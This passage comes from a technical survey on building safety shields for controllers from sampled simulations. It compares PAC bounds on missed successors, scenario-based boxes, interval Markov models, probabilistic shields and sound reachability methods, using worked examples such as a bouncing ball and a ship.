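Step 4 matters because a large table has many entries that could be wrong. With the ship's 216,000 pairs and 99% confidence in each pair separately, about 2,160 successor sets could miss too much. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, question an earlier data-driven method because it reused one confidence parameter at several stages of inference, so the probability of an error somewhere could exceed the stated value.

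In the six-cell example, a simulation can end in seven places, the six cells and the region below 0. There are eight pairs to sample, because $C_0$ and $C_5$ are unsafe from the start. The window fills exactly 5% of $C_2$, so the designer has to choose $\mu$ below 0.05 to be sure of finding it. With $\mu = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is

$$M \ge 25\,(7\ln 2 + \ln 800) = 288.4,$$

or 289 points per pair and 2,312 in total. Every true successor in this example has a probability of at least 5%, so a successor set with a missed mass of at most 4% has no gaps. With 99% confidence the whole table is therefore exact, and the program correctly deletes all four cells. Most systems have no such minimum probability, since the states reachable from a cell may overlap a neighbouring cell by an arbitrarily thin sliver.

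### Why the bound only needs to count misses

Devonport and colleagues quote a stronger theorem, in which the same number of points estimates the probability of every set $J$ to within $\mu$. That theorem is false in general. With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires 300 points. But for a single set with a true probability of 50%, an estimate from 300 points is off by more than one percentage point 69% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such estimates, requires 18,445 points.

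The bound on the missed mass still holds, because its proof uses only the case where every sampled point lies inside the set, which is always true of a sampled successor set. The designer only has to rule out a large missed mass, not estimate how likely each successor is. This takes a number of points proportional to $1/\mu$, while estimating a probability to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

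### What the ship's samples paid for

Devonport and colleagues' ship has to reach a dock within two minutes while avoiding two obstacles. The grid divides two position coordinates and the heading into 15 intervals each, which gives the 3,375 cells mentioned earlier. The three controls have four settings each, which gives 64 actions. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the bound becomes

$$M \ge 10\,(2339.4 + 26.1) = 23{,}655$$

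after rounding up. Computing the controller took only 4 minutes, compared with 18 hours for building the table. The sampling could have been faster, since each cell's successors can be computed in parallel and the program did not fully use this.

The first term in the brackets, $n_x \ln 2$, accounts for 99% of the points. It comes from counting all $2^{3375}$ sets of cells, including sets scattered across the whole harbour that no ship could reach in one five-second decision period. Devonport and colleagues point out that knowing more about the system could shrink this count considerably.

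In fact, only subsets of the true successor set matter, because no simulation can end outside it. If a cell has at most $s$ true successors, the program can record at most $2^s$ different sets, and $s \ln 2$ replaces $n_x \ln 2$. The designer has to know $s$, but not which cells the successors are. With $s = 8$ the requirement falls to

$$M \ge 10\,(8\ln 2 + 26.1) = 316.4,$$

or 317 points. At the same speed, the 18 hours would shrink to about a quarter of an hour. A limit of 8 applies, for example, when an action shifts a three-dimensional cell without changing its shape, size or orientation, since the shifted cell can overlap at most two intervals in each dimension.

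The ship's heading can vary within a cell, so the cell's image spreads out and may overlap more than 8 cells. The ship's speed limits are enough to bound the number. In five seconds the ship can travel at most 0.93 units and turn at most 0.5 radians, so from any cell it can reach at most 5 intervals in one position coordinate, 7 in the other and 5 in heading, or 175 cells in total. With this bound, each pair needs 1,474 points.

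### Confidence is cheap and accuracy is expensive

The table shows how the ship's requirement changes with $\mu$ and $\delta$, under each of the three limits on the number of successors.

| Missed mass $\mu$ | Error probability $\delta$ | All 3,375 cells | At most 175 | At most 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 23,655 | 1,474 | 317 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-12}$ | 23,793 | 1,613 | 455 |
| 0.01 | $10^{-6}$ | 236,548 | 14,740 | 3,165 |
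| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | 2,365,471 | 147,400 | 31,644 |

Making $\delta$ a million times smaller adds about 138 points in every column, because the probability of error shrinks exponentially with the number of points. Every further $1/\mu$ points divide it by $e \approx 2.72$. Making $\mu$ ten times smaller multiplies the number of points by ten, because a region of probability $\mu$ takes $1/\mu$ draws on average to find once, whatever the value of $\delta$.

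A very small $\delta$ can make a shield look safer than it is. Devonport and colleagues call it a "one in a million" event for any entry in the ship's table to be less than 90% accurate. Even if every entry meets that standard, up to 10% of the starting points in each cell may lead to successors the table doesn't record, so the probability of an accident may be far higher than one in a million. The next section works out the effect over a run of many steps.

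### Using the number of successors found

A designer who can't limit the number of successors in advance can use the number the simulations found. If a thousand random points lead to only 8 cells, the simulations are unlikely to have missed many, but if the points lead to a thousand different cells, there are probably many more.

To make this precise, suppose that $M$ points lead to $s$ different cells. Pick one point for each of these cells. The $s$ chosen points determine the recorded set, and all the other $M - s$ points lead into it. There are $\binom{M}{s}$ ways to choose the points, and $s$ could be any number from 1 to $M$. The missed mass is therefore at most $\mu$ for all pairs, with confidence $1-\delta$, if each pair satisfies

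$$\binom{M}{s}(1-\mu)^{M-s} \le \frac{\delta}{M\,n_x n_u}.$$

For the ship, a pair with 8 recorded successors needs 717 points. That is about twice as many as when the designer knows the limit beforehand, but 33 times fewer than without any limit. The designer has to fix $M$ before drawing the points. A designer who plans to add points wherever the condition fails should divide $\delta$ among the planned rounds.

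Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, use a sharper formula of this kind. They record short sequences of regions and actions instead of single successors, and count how many simulated runs are enough to include every recorded sequence. In one test, a car with a weak engine had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A million random runs contained 1,283 different sequences, and 633 of those runs were enough to include them all. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that a new random run had at most a 0.075% chance of containing an unrecorded sequence.

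### Fitting a box instead

Instead of listing successors individually, the program can also fit the smallest box that contains all the simulated endpoints and count every cell that overlaps the box as a successor. This applies the scenario approach, which handles optimisation problems with infinitely many constraints by solving them with $N$ randomly drawn constraints. A theorem bounds the probability that the solution violates a new one. Here each endpoint is a constraint, because the box has to contain it.

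For a convex problem with $d$ unknown numbers, a bound that Wu and colleagues quote guarantees a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$. A box in $k$ dimensions has a lower and an upper limit in each, so $d = 2k$ and the bound requires

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 2k\right).$$

In two dimensions, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10^{-9}$, this gives 4,945 points.

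The number $2k$ appears because at most $2k$ endpoints determine the box, one for each face. If we draw $N + 1$ points and set one aside at random, its endpoint can lie outside the box around the others only if it is one of the $2k$ that determine the box around all $N + 1$. The missed mass is therefore at most $2k/(N+1)$ on average. For 4,945 points in two dimensions, this bound is about 0.08%. The 1% figure is larger because it also allows for unlucky draws.

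The box's main advantage is that the number of points per pair does not depend on the size of the grid. The 2023 grid for the ball has about 900,000 cells and two actions. Counting all subsets would require about 62 million points per pair at $\mu = 0.01$, compared with 4,945 for the box. With $\beta = 10^{-9}$ for each of the 1.8 million pairs, the probability of an error anywhere in the table is at most 0.18%. If each point took as long as in Brorholt and colleagues' timings, building the table would take about three hours. The number of points per pair also grows slowly with dimension, reaching 6,545 in six dimensions. But if the designer knows that a cell has at most 8 successors, the subset bound needs only 2,627 points for the same guarantee and adds no false successors.

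Sometimes a box adds very few false successors. In the example with the ball's height between 0.38 and 0.40 m, the cell's four corners led to only two of its five true successors. A box around those four endpoints overlaps all five, plus one cell that the ball can't reach.

Near a jump, however, a box can make a safe cell look unsafe. Suppose the ball is between 1.08 and 1.10 m up and falling at between 10.48 and 10.50 m/s. From about 10% of this cell, the ball is still in the air after 0.1 seconds, falling at about 11.5 m/s. From the rest, it has just bounced and is rising at 9.7 m/s or more. All these endpoints lie within 2 cm of the ground, so the smallest box around them also contains states in which the ball is almost still on the ground, which count as dead. A hit can't help when the ball is this far below 4 m, so both actions look unsafe and the program deletes the cell. But the ball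 has enough energy to climb past 4 m even after the weakest bounce.

The designer can fix this by fitting one box to the rising endpoints and another to the falling ones. Two boxes have eight limits instead of four, which raises the number of points required from 4,945 to 5,745.

### Why the points must be independent

Every bound so far either multiplies the probabilities of independent draws or requires the draws to be interchangeable. Coppola and colleagues note that the scenario approach requires independent samples. These bounds therefore don't apply to Coshy's fixed lattice.

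Shifting the whole lattice by a random distance can still leave it likely to miss dangerous states. Suppose the dangerous states form thin stripes with the same spacing as the lattice and fill 5% of the cell. Then either every point hits a stripe or every point misses, so the lattice misses the danger with probability 95%, however many points it has.

A designer who wants even coverage can instead divide the cell into $M$ equal boxes and draw one random point in each. The points are still independent, so if a region fills a share $\mu_i$ of box $i$, they all miss it with probability $\prod_i (1-\mu_i)$. The average of the $\mu_i$ is $\mu$, so this product is never larger than $(1-\mu)^M$ and the subset bound still holds. This method may also do much better than the bound. If the program divides $C_2$ into 59 equal intervals, two of them lie wholly inside the window, so it always finds the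 jump.

### When the simulator is random

Devonport and colleagues assume that an action has a single outcome from each state. Samari and colleagues note that there is much more research on these deterministic systems than on random ones. If outcomes are random, the program can draw a state and an outcome together, and the same bounds apply to the combined draw.

The missed mass now combines two risks. A missed mass of 1% could mean that every state in the cell has a 1% chance of an unrecorded outcome, or that 1% of the states always lead to one. Wu and colleagues therefore use three separate quantities. With confidence $1-\delta$ over the samples, a share of at least $1-\alpha_1$ of the states must each have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of a safe next step.

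One of their methods uses Markov's inequality to get from the combined risk to the two separate ones. If the combined missed mass is at most $\mu$, a fraction of at most $\mu/\alpha_2$ of the states can have a risk above $\alpha_2$. To get both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ down to 1%, the designer needs $\mu = 0.0001$. For a two-dimensional box with $\beta = 10^{-9}$, this raises the number of points from 4,945 to 494,466.

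Wu and colleagues also simulate several outcomes from each sampled state, which can give stronger guarantees but requires a simulator that can restart from the same state. Their aim differs from a shield's because they certify that a given system will probably stay within one safe set for the next step, without using a grid or choosing actions.

### Intervals instead of yes or no

In the safety game, a successor is either possible or impossible. This can be too strict for a noisy system, because a single extremely unlikely accident is enough to forbid an action. An interval Markov decision process is a finite model that instead gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each transition. The controller picks an action, and the opponent picks any probabilities that are within the limits and add up to 1. The controller aims to maximize the worst-case probability of success.

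Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, estimate these limits from random transitions. For each cell and action, their program

1. collects the sampled transitions that start in the cell,
2. enlarges each endpoint into a box that contains the outcomes of all other states in the cell under the same noise, using known Lipschitz constants,
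3. counts the boxes that lie entirely inside each possible successor, and those that at least touch it, and
4. computes a lower limit from the first count and an upper limit from the second.

Step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from a count. The limits hold for every state in the cell because of step 2.

These limits are estimates of probabilities, so their accuracy improves at the slower $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. The number of transitions is also a problem, because with 30 intervals in each of four dimensions, a cell can have 810,000 successors, each with its own limits. Nazeri and colleagues avoid this with what they call a factored model, which assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent. The probability of reaching a cell is then the product of one probability per coordinate, so the program only has to estimate 4 × 30 = 120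 probabilities for each cell and action.

The test systems included a vehicle that steers around an obstacle and a robot that moves in a plane. Both had to reach a target. The table gives the probability of success that the computed model guarantees from the starting state, with 95% confidence.

| System | Samples per cell and action | Unfactored model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
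| | 5,000 | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Robot, 4 dimensions | 1,000 | Out of memory | 50.2% |
| | 5,000 | Out of memory | 78.8% |
| | 25,000 | Out of memory | 86.8% |

For the robot, the factored model took up 3.4 gigabytes instead of 80. With 25,000 samples, building it took 2.3 hours.

The bouncing ball does not meet the conditions for this method. One random factor determines both its height and its velocity after a bounce, so the noise in the two coordinates is not independent. Nazeri and colleagues prove that no factored model can be sound, however wide its intervals are, if the joint transition probabilities on the grid are not the products of the coordinates' separate probabilities. The ball's velocity also jumps when it lands, so its dynamics have no Lipschitz constant.

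A sampled safety game counts unseen transitions as impossible, whereas the interval model always allows them some probability. If none of $N$ samples touches a successor, the upper limit on its probability is $1 - \bar\beta^{1/N}$, where $\bar\beta$ is the error probability allowed for that one limit. This is the $(1-\mu)^M$ calculation from the start of this section, solved for $\mu$. For the robot, this limit is about 2.4% with 1,000 samples and 0.1% with 25,000.

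As a result, the model cannot give a useful safety guarantee without a time limit. The opponent can give every unsafe cell a small probability at every step, so the play eventually reaches one. Nazeri and colleagues show that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every state, for every controller and any amount of data. They suggest that the designer supply a maximum size for the noise, so that the program can rule out some transitions.

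## Why a confident abstraction does not make runs almost surely safe

The PAC bound on the missed mass applies to single steps and does not limit the probability that a run of many steps ends in an accident. In the six-cell example, the table misses 5% of one cell under one action, and every run under the resulting shield ends in an accident.

### Four claims about a shield

Four claims about a finished shield are easy to confuse:

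- **Sure safety:** no run that the shield allows is unsafe.
- **Almost-sure safety:** unsafe runs have total probability zero.
- **Probabilistic safety:** a run is unsafe with probability at most $p$, usually within a stated number of steps.
- **The PAC bound:** with confidence $1-\delta$, every sampled successor set has a missed mass of at most $\mu$.

Sure safety involves no probability. In almost-sure and probabilistic safety, the probability is over the system's own randomness, which includes the noise in its dynamics and, if they are random, its starting state and the agent's choices. The PAC bound involves two other probabilities. The confidence $1-\delta$ is over the points the designer drew, and $\mu$ is over one more random point in a cell.

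Sure safety implies almost-sure safety, which implies probabilistic safety for every $p$. The PAC bound implies none of them. It doesn't follow from them either, since a shield can be surely safe even if its table misses half of the true successors, as long as the missing ones are safe.

In a finite model, sure and almost-sure safety are the same. An unsafe run reaches an unsafe state after finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so if one unsafe run exists, the probability of an accident is above zero. In a continuous model, they can differ. Suppose the bouncing ball came to rest only if a bounce kept exactly 85% of its speed. The percentage kept is uniform between 85% and 97%, so this could happen but would have probability zero. The difference rarely matters in practice.

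Confusing $\delta$ with $p$ is a more serious mistake. Suppose a company installs the same shield on 1,000 ships. If each voyage has an independent 1% chance of an accident, the company should expect about ten accidents per thousand voyages. If $\delta$ is 1%, there is up to a 1% chance that the table is less accurate than stated, in which case all 1,000 ships have the same gaps in their shields.

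### How a run finds the gap

The table sampled with $n = 3$ misses only the jump from the window $[2.45, 2.50)$ in $C_2$ to the unsafe cell $C_5$. Outside this window, *hold* moves the state halfway towards 2.47.

From $x = 3.2$, an agent that keeps holding passes through 2.835, 2.6525, 2.5613, 2.5156 and 2.4928. The last value is in the window, so the sixth *hold* takes the state to 5.4928, which is unsafe.

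The agent cannot avoid this by drifting, because that only takes it to $C_1$ or $C_2$, where the shield allows only *hold*. Each *hold* halves the distance between the state and 2.47, until the state is in the window. Every run that starts in $C_1$ to $C_4$ therefore ends in an accident after at most 11 decisions.

Each run in the next table starts at a random point in $C_2$. The last column shows the share of runs that would still be safe if every step had an independent 5% chance of an accident.

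| Decisions | Starting states that have led to an accident | Runs still safe | Still safe if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 to 2.50 | 95% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 2.43 to 2.53 | 90% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 2.39 to 2.59 | 80% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 2.31 to 2.71 | 60% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 2.15 to 2.95 | 20% | 77.4% |
| 6 | All of $C_2$ | 0% | 73.5% |

Each *hold* halves distances, so the range of starting states that end in the window doubles with every decision until it covers the whole cell.

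Many controllers concentrate states in a similar way. The voltage converter's controller, for instance, has to keep the output near 15 volts, so its runs probably spend most of their time in a small part of the grid. A gap in that part matters far more than a gap of the same size elsewhere, which may not matter at all. If the window in $C_2$ were at $[2.05, 2.10)$, the missed mass would still be 5%, but the run from 3.2 would stay above 2.47 and never enter the window.

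### Multiplying the one-step bounds

Devonport and colleagues do derive a bound for whole runs. If a controller meets its specification in the finite game, then for a run of $m$ steps in the real system their theorem gives

$$P_S\big(P_u(\text{the run meets the specification}) \ge (1-\mu)^m\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

with a small tolerance because the game tracks cells instead of exact states. The outer probability $P_S$ is over the designer's samples.

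The inner probability $P_u$ is a product of one-step probabilities. It is computed as if each step started from a new point drawn independently from the sampling distribution of the current cell, regardless of where in that cell the previous step ended. Under this assumption, each step leads to a recorded successor with probability at least $1-\mu$, so all $m$ steps do so with probability at least $(1-\mu)^m$.

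A real ship's next state depends on its current state. Even if its starting state $x_0$ is a random point of the first cell, its next state $x_1$ generally has a different distribution from a random point of the second cell. A real run therefore violates the theorem's assumption at the second step, or at the first step if the starting state is fixed, as in the two example trajectories that Devonport and colleagues show.

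For a real run, the correct product uses conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{all } m \text{ steps recorded}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(\text{step } i \text{ recorded} \mid \text{steps } 1, \ldots, i-1 \text{ recorded}).$$

The PAC bound limits only the first factor, and only for a random start. In the table above, the chance that a still-safe run has an accident is 5% at the first decision, then rises to 5.3%, 11%, 25%, 67% and finally 100%.

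*Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) gives two examples of the same problem. In one, every run from the starting cell enters a part of a second cell where every state leads to an unsafe cell. Uniform samples from the second cell also include points that lead to safety, so some runs appear to survive, although none do. In the other, a number between 0 and 1 halves at each step until it is at most $\lambda$, and then jumps back to about one half. If $\lambda = 0.001$, only 0.1% of starting states jump at the first step, but every run jumps within 11 steps.

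In a 2024 paper, Coppola and colleagues object that chaining uniformly sampled steps violates the assumptions of the PAC bound. Devonport and colleagues define a relation between their finite model and the real system, and Coppola and colleagues conclude that it does not hold. That conclusion seems too strong, because the relation covers only one step from a random point, and the bound on the missed mass does establish it. The mistake is to apply $(1-\mu)^m$ to runs of the real system.

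A weaker bound is possible if the designer knows how much runs concentrate. Suppose that, for any cell and action, the distribution of the run's state within the cell is never more than $K$ times as dense as the sampling distribution. Then each step leads to an unrecorded successor with probability at most $K\mu$. Over $m$ steps, the probability of at least one such step is at most $mK\mu$, whether or not the steps are independent. In $C_2$, however, $K$ can double with every *hold*.

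For the bouncing ball, $K$ has no upper limit. Hitting a slowly falling ball sets its speed to exactly 4 m/s, so 0.1 seconds later it is falling at exactly 4.981 m/s. All states with this velocity lie on a line of zero area in the grid, which random points almost surely miss. An accident from these states could therefore go unrecorded even if the missed mass were zero. This is probably harmless for the ball, because nearby states behave alike in free flight, but with a black-box simulator there is no way to tell whether nearby states behave alike.

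Even if the theorem holds as stated, it guarantees little for the ship. With $\mu = 0.1$ and one decision every five seconds, the two-minute task takes up to 24 steps, so the guaranteed probability of a safe run is only $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. To raise this to 99%, the designer would need $\mu \approx 0.00042$, which requires about 5.7 million points per cell and action. At the same speed, building the table would take about 179 days instead of 18 hours.

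### When the run never ends

A shield often has to work for as long as the machine is switched on. If every step has at least a fixed probability $q > 0$ of causing an accident, whatever happened before, the probability of surviving $m$ steps is at most $(1-q)^m$. This bound approaches zero as $m$ grows, so an accident eventually happens with probability 1.

If $q$ were one in a million, the ball's controller would have about a 0.1% chance of an accident in a 120-second run of 1,200 decisions. The chance would rise to 58% over a full day of 864,000 decisions, and an accident would be practically certain over a year.

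The missed mass is not the same as $q$, because a run may never visit the states that the table misses. The risk can also shrink over time. If it starts at 1% and halves at every step, the total probability of an accident is at most 2%, even over an endless run. To prove almost-sure safety, the designer has to show that the run never reaches gaps that lead to unsafe cells, or eventually stops reaching them, and a positive upper bound on the missed mass is not enough to show either.

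### An agent that seeks reward

In the six-cell example, the dynamics drive every run into the gap. A learning agent can also steer towards a gap if an action that the shield wrongly allows earns more reward than the alternatives. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the gap, because training makes it more likely to repeat actions that earned high reward.

Several of the systems that Brorholt and colleagues tested reward the agent for approaching the edge of the safe set:

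- The car should follow the car in front as closely as possible without crashing.
- The oil pump should keep the volume of oil low to reduce wear, but not below a minimum.
- Each hit on the ball costs the player 1, so the player saves by waiting as long as the shield allows.

If the shield wrongly lets the player wait a little longer, a good cost-saving policy may do so at every opportunity, while an agent that chooses at random would do so only by chance. Uniform sampling misses this difference because it measures how common the bad states are in a cell, not how strongly the policy favors them.

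A penalty for accidents has the opposite effect. Brorholt and colleagues tested their shields with a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and so would challenge the shield less. That makes sense if the trained agent has learned to avoid accidents. But if the accident is so rare that it never happens in training, the agent learns only that the action brings a high reward.

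### Sampling whole runs

To make a claim about real runs, the designer can sample whole runs instead of single steps. Coppola and colleagues (2024) draw a random starting state and a random sequence of $H$ actions, then simulate all $H$ steps without resetting the state, so the samples include any dependence between steps. This gives a PAC bound $\varepsilon$ on the probability that a new random run does something absent from the finite model.

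In the six-cell example, a single run of 11 decisions under the sampled shield would reveal the accident from any starting state, whereas 59 random single steps from $C_2$ still have a 5% chance of missing it.

The initial bound covers only random actions, but a controller chooses its actions. A starting state might cause trouble under just one of the $|A|^H$ possible sequences, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, and a random sequence would rarely reveal it. To cover freely chosen actions, Coppola and colleagues multiply $\varepsilon$ by $|A|^H$. For the car in the valley, two actions and five choices give a factor of 32, which raises the bound from 0.075% to 2.4%. They kept the number of choices this low by holding each action for 50 time steps. The ball's player makes 1,200 choices per run, so the factor is about $10^{361}$ and the bound is useless.

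The factor disappears if the designer trains the agent first and then samples runs with the agent in control. Coppola and colleagues trained a controller for the car in 50,000 episodes and checked it with 950,000 more runs, which gave a bound of 1.4%. This controller reached the top about 39 time steps sooner on average than the one computed from the finite model. A true shield works for any agent, but this bound applies only to the controller that was tested, so retraining it would require new runs.

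The bound also covers only the sampled horizon $H$ unless the designer knows more about the system. For a linear system with three actions, Coppola and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.2% over four steps. They extended it to a fifth step using a limit on how strongly the system can squeeze states together, but this extension multiplied the bound by 11.4, to about 14%. However, this system pulls all states towards one point, and after five steps every run stays in the same region. A million new runs of five steps therefore gave a bound of 6.2% for any horizon. *Hold* also pulls states towards a point, but that point lies in the window, and a designer who didn't know about the jump might wrongly apply the same argument to *Hold*.

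The bound covers only starting states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If the machine always starts in a region that fills 1% of the state space, a 1% bound for uniformly random starts still allows every real run to end in an accident. In the 2023 model, the ball always starts at rest, at a height between 7 and 10 m. These states have zero area in the grid, so the designer should draw the starting heights from that range and set the velocity to zero.

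### When missing entries do no harm

Brorholt and colleagues make no claim that their sampled shields are surely safe, but they expect the finite game to absorb small errors. Even a table with many gaps can in fact give a surely safe shield. Let $W$ be the set of safe cells in the sampled game, all lying inside the safety property, and let $\nu(C)$ be the actions that the shield allows in cell $C$. The shield is surely safe from every state in $W$ if

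$$\mathrm{Succ}(C,a) \subseteq W \quad \text{for all } C \in W \text{ and } a \in \nu(C).$$

Here $\mathrm{Succ}$ is the exact successor set, so a run that starts in $W$ can never leave it, no matter which entries are missing from the table.

This condition also suggests a way to check a table with fewer samples. After solving the game, the designer can draw new random points in each safe cell, simulate every allowed action, and count only the outcomes outside $W$. Because $W$ was fixed before these points were drawn, the designer doesn't have to allow for every possible successor set. For a table the size of the ship's, with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, 261 points per cell and action are enough, instead of 23,655. If no point lands outside $W$, the designer can bound just the harmful part of the missed mass.

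This bound still applies only to single steps, and the check could miss a harmful window just as the original samples did. The robustness argument therefore needs evidence from whole runs, such as the confidence intervals discussed later.

### Shields that allow some risk

Sure safety may be impossible, or may restrict the agent so much that it can hardly act. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a limit $p$ on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. The method applies to finite Markov decision processes with known transition probabilities.

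An earlier kind of probabilistic shield blocks an action if its risk is too many times higher than the lowest risk available in the current state. This does not limit the total risk. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of an accident, then faces another 10% risk that it can't avoid. The total risk is 10% if the agent chooses the safe action both times, 19% if it takes one risky action, and 27.1% if it takes two. With $p = 20\%$, the shield may allow the second risky action only if the agent didn't take the first, so it has to remember earlier choices.

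Even a shield with memory cannot always enforce the limit and allow every safe policy. Suppose the agent is sent to one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a safe action and a fatal one. With $p = 50\%$, a safe policy may take the fatal action in one room but not in both. When the agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the shield can't determine what the agent would have done in the other. Heck and colleagues prove that for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. At $p = 0$, an ordinary shield can do both.

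They propose several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the choices it can't observe. It always keeps the risk within the limit $p$, but in their experiments it allowed the same actions as an ordinary shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but the total risk can exceed $p$. Intermediate shields start with only the safest actions and gradually allow others based on a record of the agent's choices, as long as the worst policy they allow stays within the limit.

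A designer with a simulator could estimate the transition probabilities for such a shield by sampling each cell, but this would bring back the assumption that every step starts from a new random point. In the six-cell example, even a perfect estimate would give *hold* in $C_2$ a 5% chance of leading to $C_5$. Over six decisions, the chance of an accident in the finite model would be 26.5%. A shield that allows up to a 30% chance over six decisions would let the agent keep holding, although every run from $C_2$ ends in an accident within that time.

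## Making the successor sets sound

To guarantee that no run is ever unsafe, the designer needs a table that contains every true successor. Write $\overline{\mathrm{Succ}}(C,a)$ for the successor set in such a table. The finite game is a sound abstraction if

$$\mathrm{Succ}(C,a) \subseteq \overline{\mathrm{Succ}}(C,a) \quad \text{for every cell } C \text{ and action } a.$$

The safety theorem then applies again, because the opponent in the game can make every move the real system can make. The check for unsafe cells must also be sound, so a cell may initially count as safe only if it lies entirely inside $\varphi$.

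Running more simulations of a black box cannot make the successor sets sound, because a window like the one in $C_2$ could always lie between the sampled points. The designer has to know something else about the system, and any of three kinds of knowledge is enough: the system's equations, a limit on how fast nearby states can separate, or an order between states that the system preserves.

### Propagating whole sets

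A reachability tool uses the equations to compute where a whole cell goes, rather than following individual points. For the ball under *nohit*, the computation is roughly as follows.

1. Represent the starting cell as a geometric shape.
2. Divide the decision period into short time steps. For each step, compute a shape that contains every state the ball can have during that step.
3. If the shape touches the ground, apply the bounce to the part that touches it, with every damping factor from 0.85 to 0.97.
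4. Follow both the part that has bounced and the part that hasn't until the period ends.
5. Record every cell that the final shapes touch.

When the tool can't compute a shape exactly, it uses a slightly larger one that contains it. The final shapes therefore include every state the system can end in, and usually some states it can't reach.

Brorholt and colleagues compared this approach with sampling on the bouncing ball, using the tool JuliaReach. They replaced the ball's random outcomes with free choices by the opponent, as step 3 does.

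| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n = 4$ | 19 min | Shield with no unsafe run in testing |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state declared unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield that is safe by construction |
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n = 4$ | 2 min 14 s | Shield with no unsafe run in testing |
| 0.02 | JuliaReach | Not reported | No proof that a safe strategy exists |

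At width 0.01, the successful JuliaReach computation took 130 times as long as sampling. The grid has 3.6 million cells and two actions, so JuliaReach had to solve 7.2 million reachability problems of 100 time steps each, at about 20 milliseconds per problem. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach, because its motion between bounces follows linear equations and nonlinear systems take longer.

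The run at time step 0.002 produced no shield even though one existed, since the shorter time step gave a sound shield on the same cells. At width 0.02, JuliaReach may have added too many false successors, or the exact game on those cells may have no safe strategy. The sampled shields at that width don't settle which explanation is right, because they may exist only because sampling missed some successors.

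### How false successors raise a false alarm

Suppose a program determines only the time step in which the ball lands, which leaves the landing time uncertain by 0.002 seconds. If the ball lands at 10 m/s and keeps 85% of its speed, it rises at 8.5 m/s, so its height is uncertain by 1.7 cm, or almost two cells of width 1 cm. The opponent can always choose the lowest height, where the ball has 0.17 joules per kilogram less energy than at the highest. Halving the time step halves this energy loss.

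The opponent can impose such a loss at every bounce, on top of what it already gains from the grid. If the player's hits can't make up for the combined losses, the ball eventually reaches a cell from which it can't climb to 4 m. The deletions that follow may spread to the starting state.

Rotating systems have a similar problem if the program represents sets as boxes. The smallest upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If the program draws a new box after each of eight such turns, the sides grow by a factor of 16, although the real set has returned to its original position and size. Shapes that can rotate with the system, such as parallelograms, avoid much of this growth.

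Comparing a sound table with a sampled one can show how large both errors are. The sampled game keeps every truly safe cell, and the sound game keeps only truly safe ones. If both shields allow an action or both forbid it, the exact game does the same, so only the actions on which they differ remain uncertain. At width 0.01, the two shields for the ball largely agreed, and JuliaReach's was slightly stricter.

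### Enlarging each simulated end state

A designer without equations may still know how fast nearby states separate. Suppose that $f(x,a)$ is the state one decision period after $x$ under action $a$, and that a Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$\|f(x,a) - f(y,a)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

for all states $x$ and $y$ in the cell. Here $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest difference in any coordinate. If every state in the cell lies within $r$ of a sample point, every true end state lies within $Lr$ of a simulated one. The program therefore draws a box that extends $Lr$ in each direction around every simulated end state, and records all the cells that these boxes touch.

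For a ball in free flight, one decision period gives

$$p' = p + 0.1\,v - 0.04905, \qquad v' = v - 0.981.$$

If two balls differ by at most $r$ in height and in velocity, then 0.1 seconds later their heights differ by at most $1.1r$, so $L = 1.1$ is enough. One cell of width 0.02 covers heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and velocities from −3.00 to −2.98 m/s. Its centre is within $r = 0.01$ of every state in the cell. A simulation from the centre ends at 4.662 m and −3.971 m/s, and the program extends this point by $Lr = 0.011$ in each direction. The box covers heights from 4.651 to 4.673 m and velocities from −3.982 to −3.960 m/s, and it touches six cells. The ball can reach four of them. The box touches the other two only because its upper velocity limit lies exactly on the grid line at −3.96 m/s.

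Here a single simulation gives a sound successor set because the constant is known. Without it, even sixteen simulations would prove nothing about the states between them. Sampling the centre works better than sampling the corners, because a box around a corner extends outwards into states that the cell may not reach. To reduce false successors, the program can divide the cell into smaller boxes and simulate from the centre of each. With nine boxes, $r$ falls to a third and the two false successors disappear.

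Samari and colleagues stress that this kind of guarantee is deterministic, so it needs no confidence level. If the sample points cover the whole cell and $L$ is correct, the table has no missing successors. However, the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, because halving $r$ takes $2^k$ times as many points.

### Growth bounds

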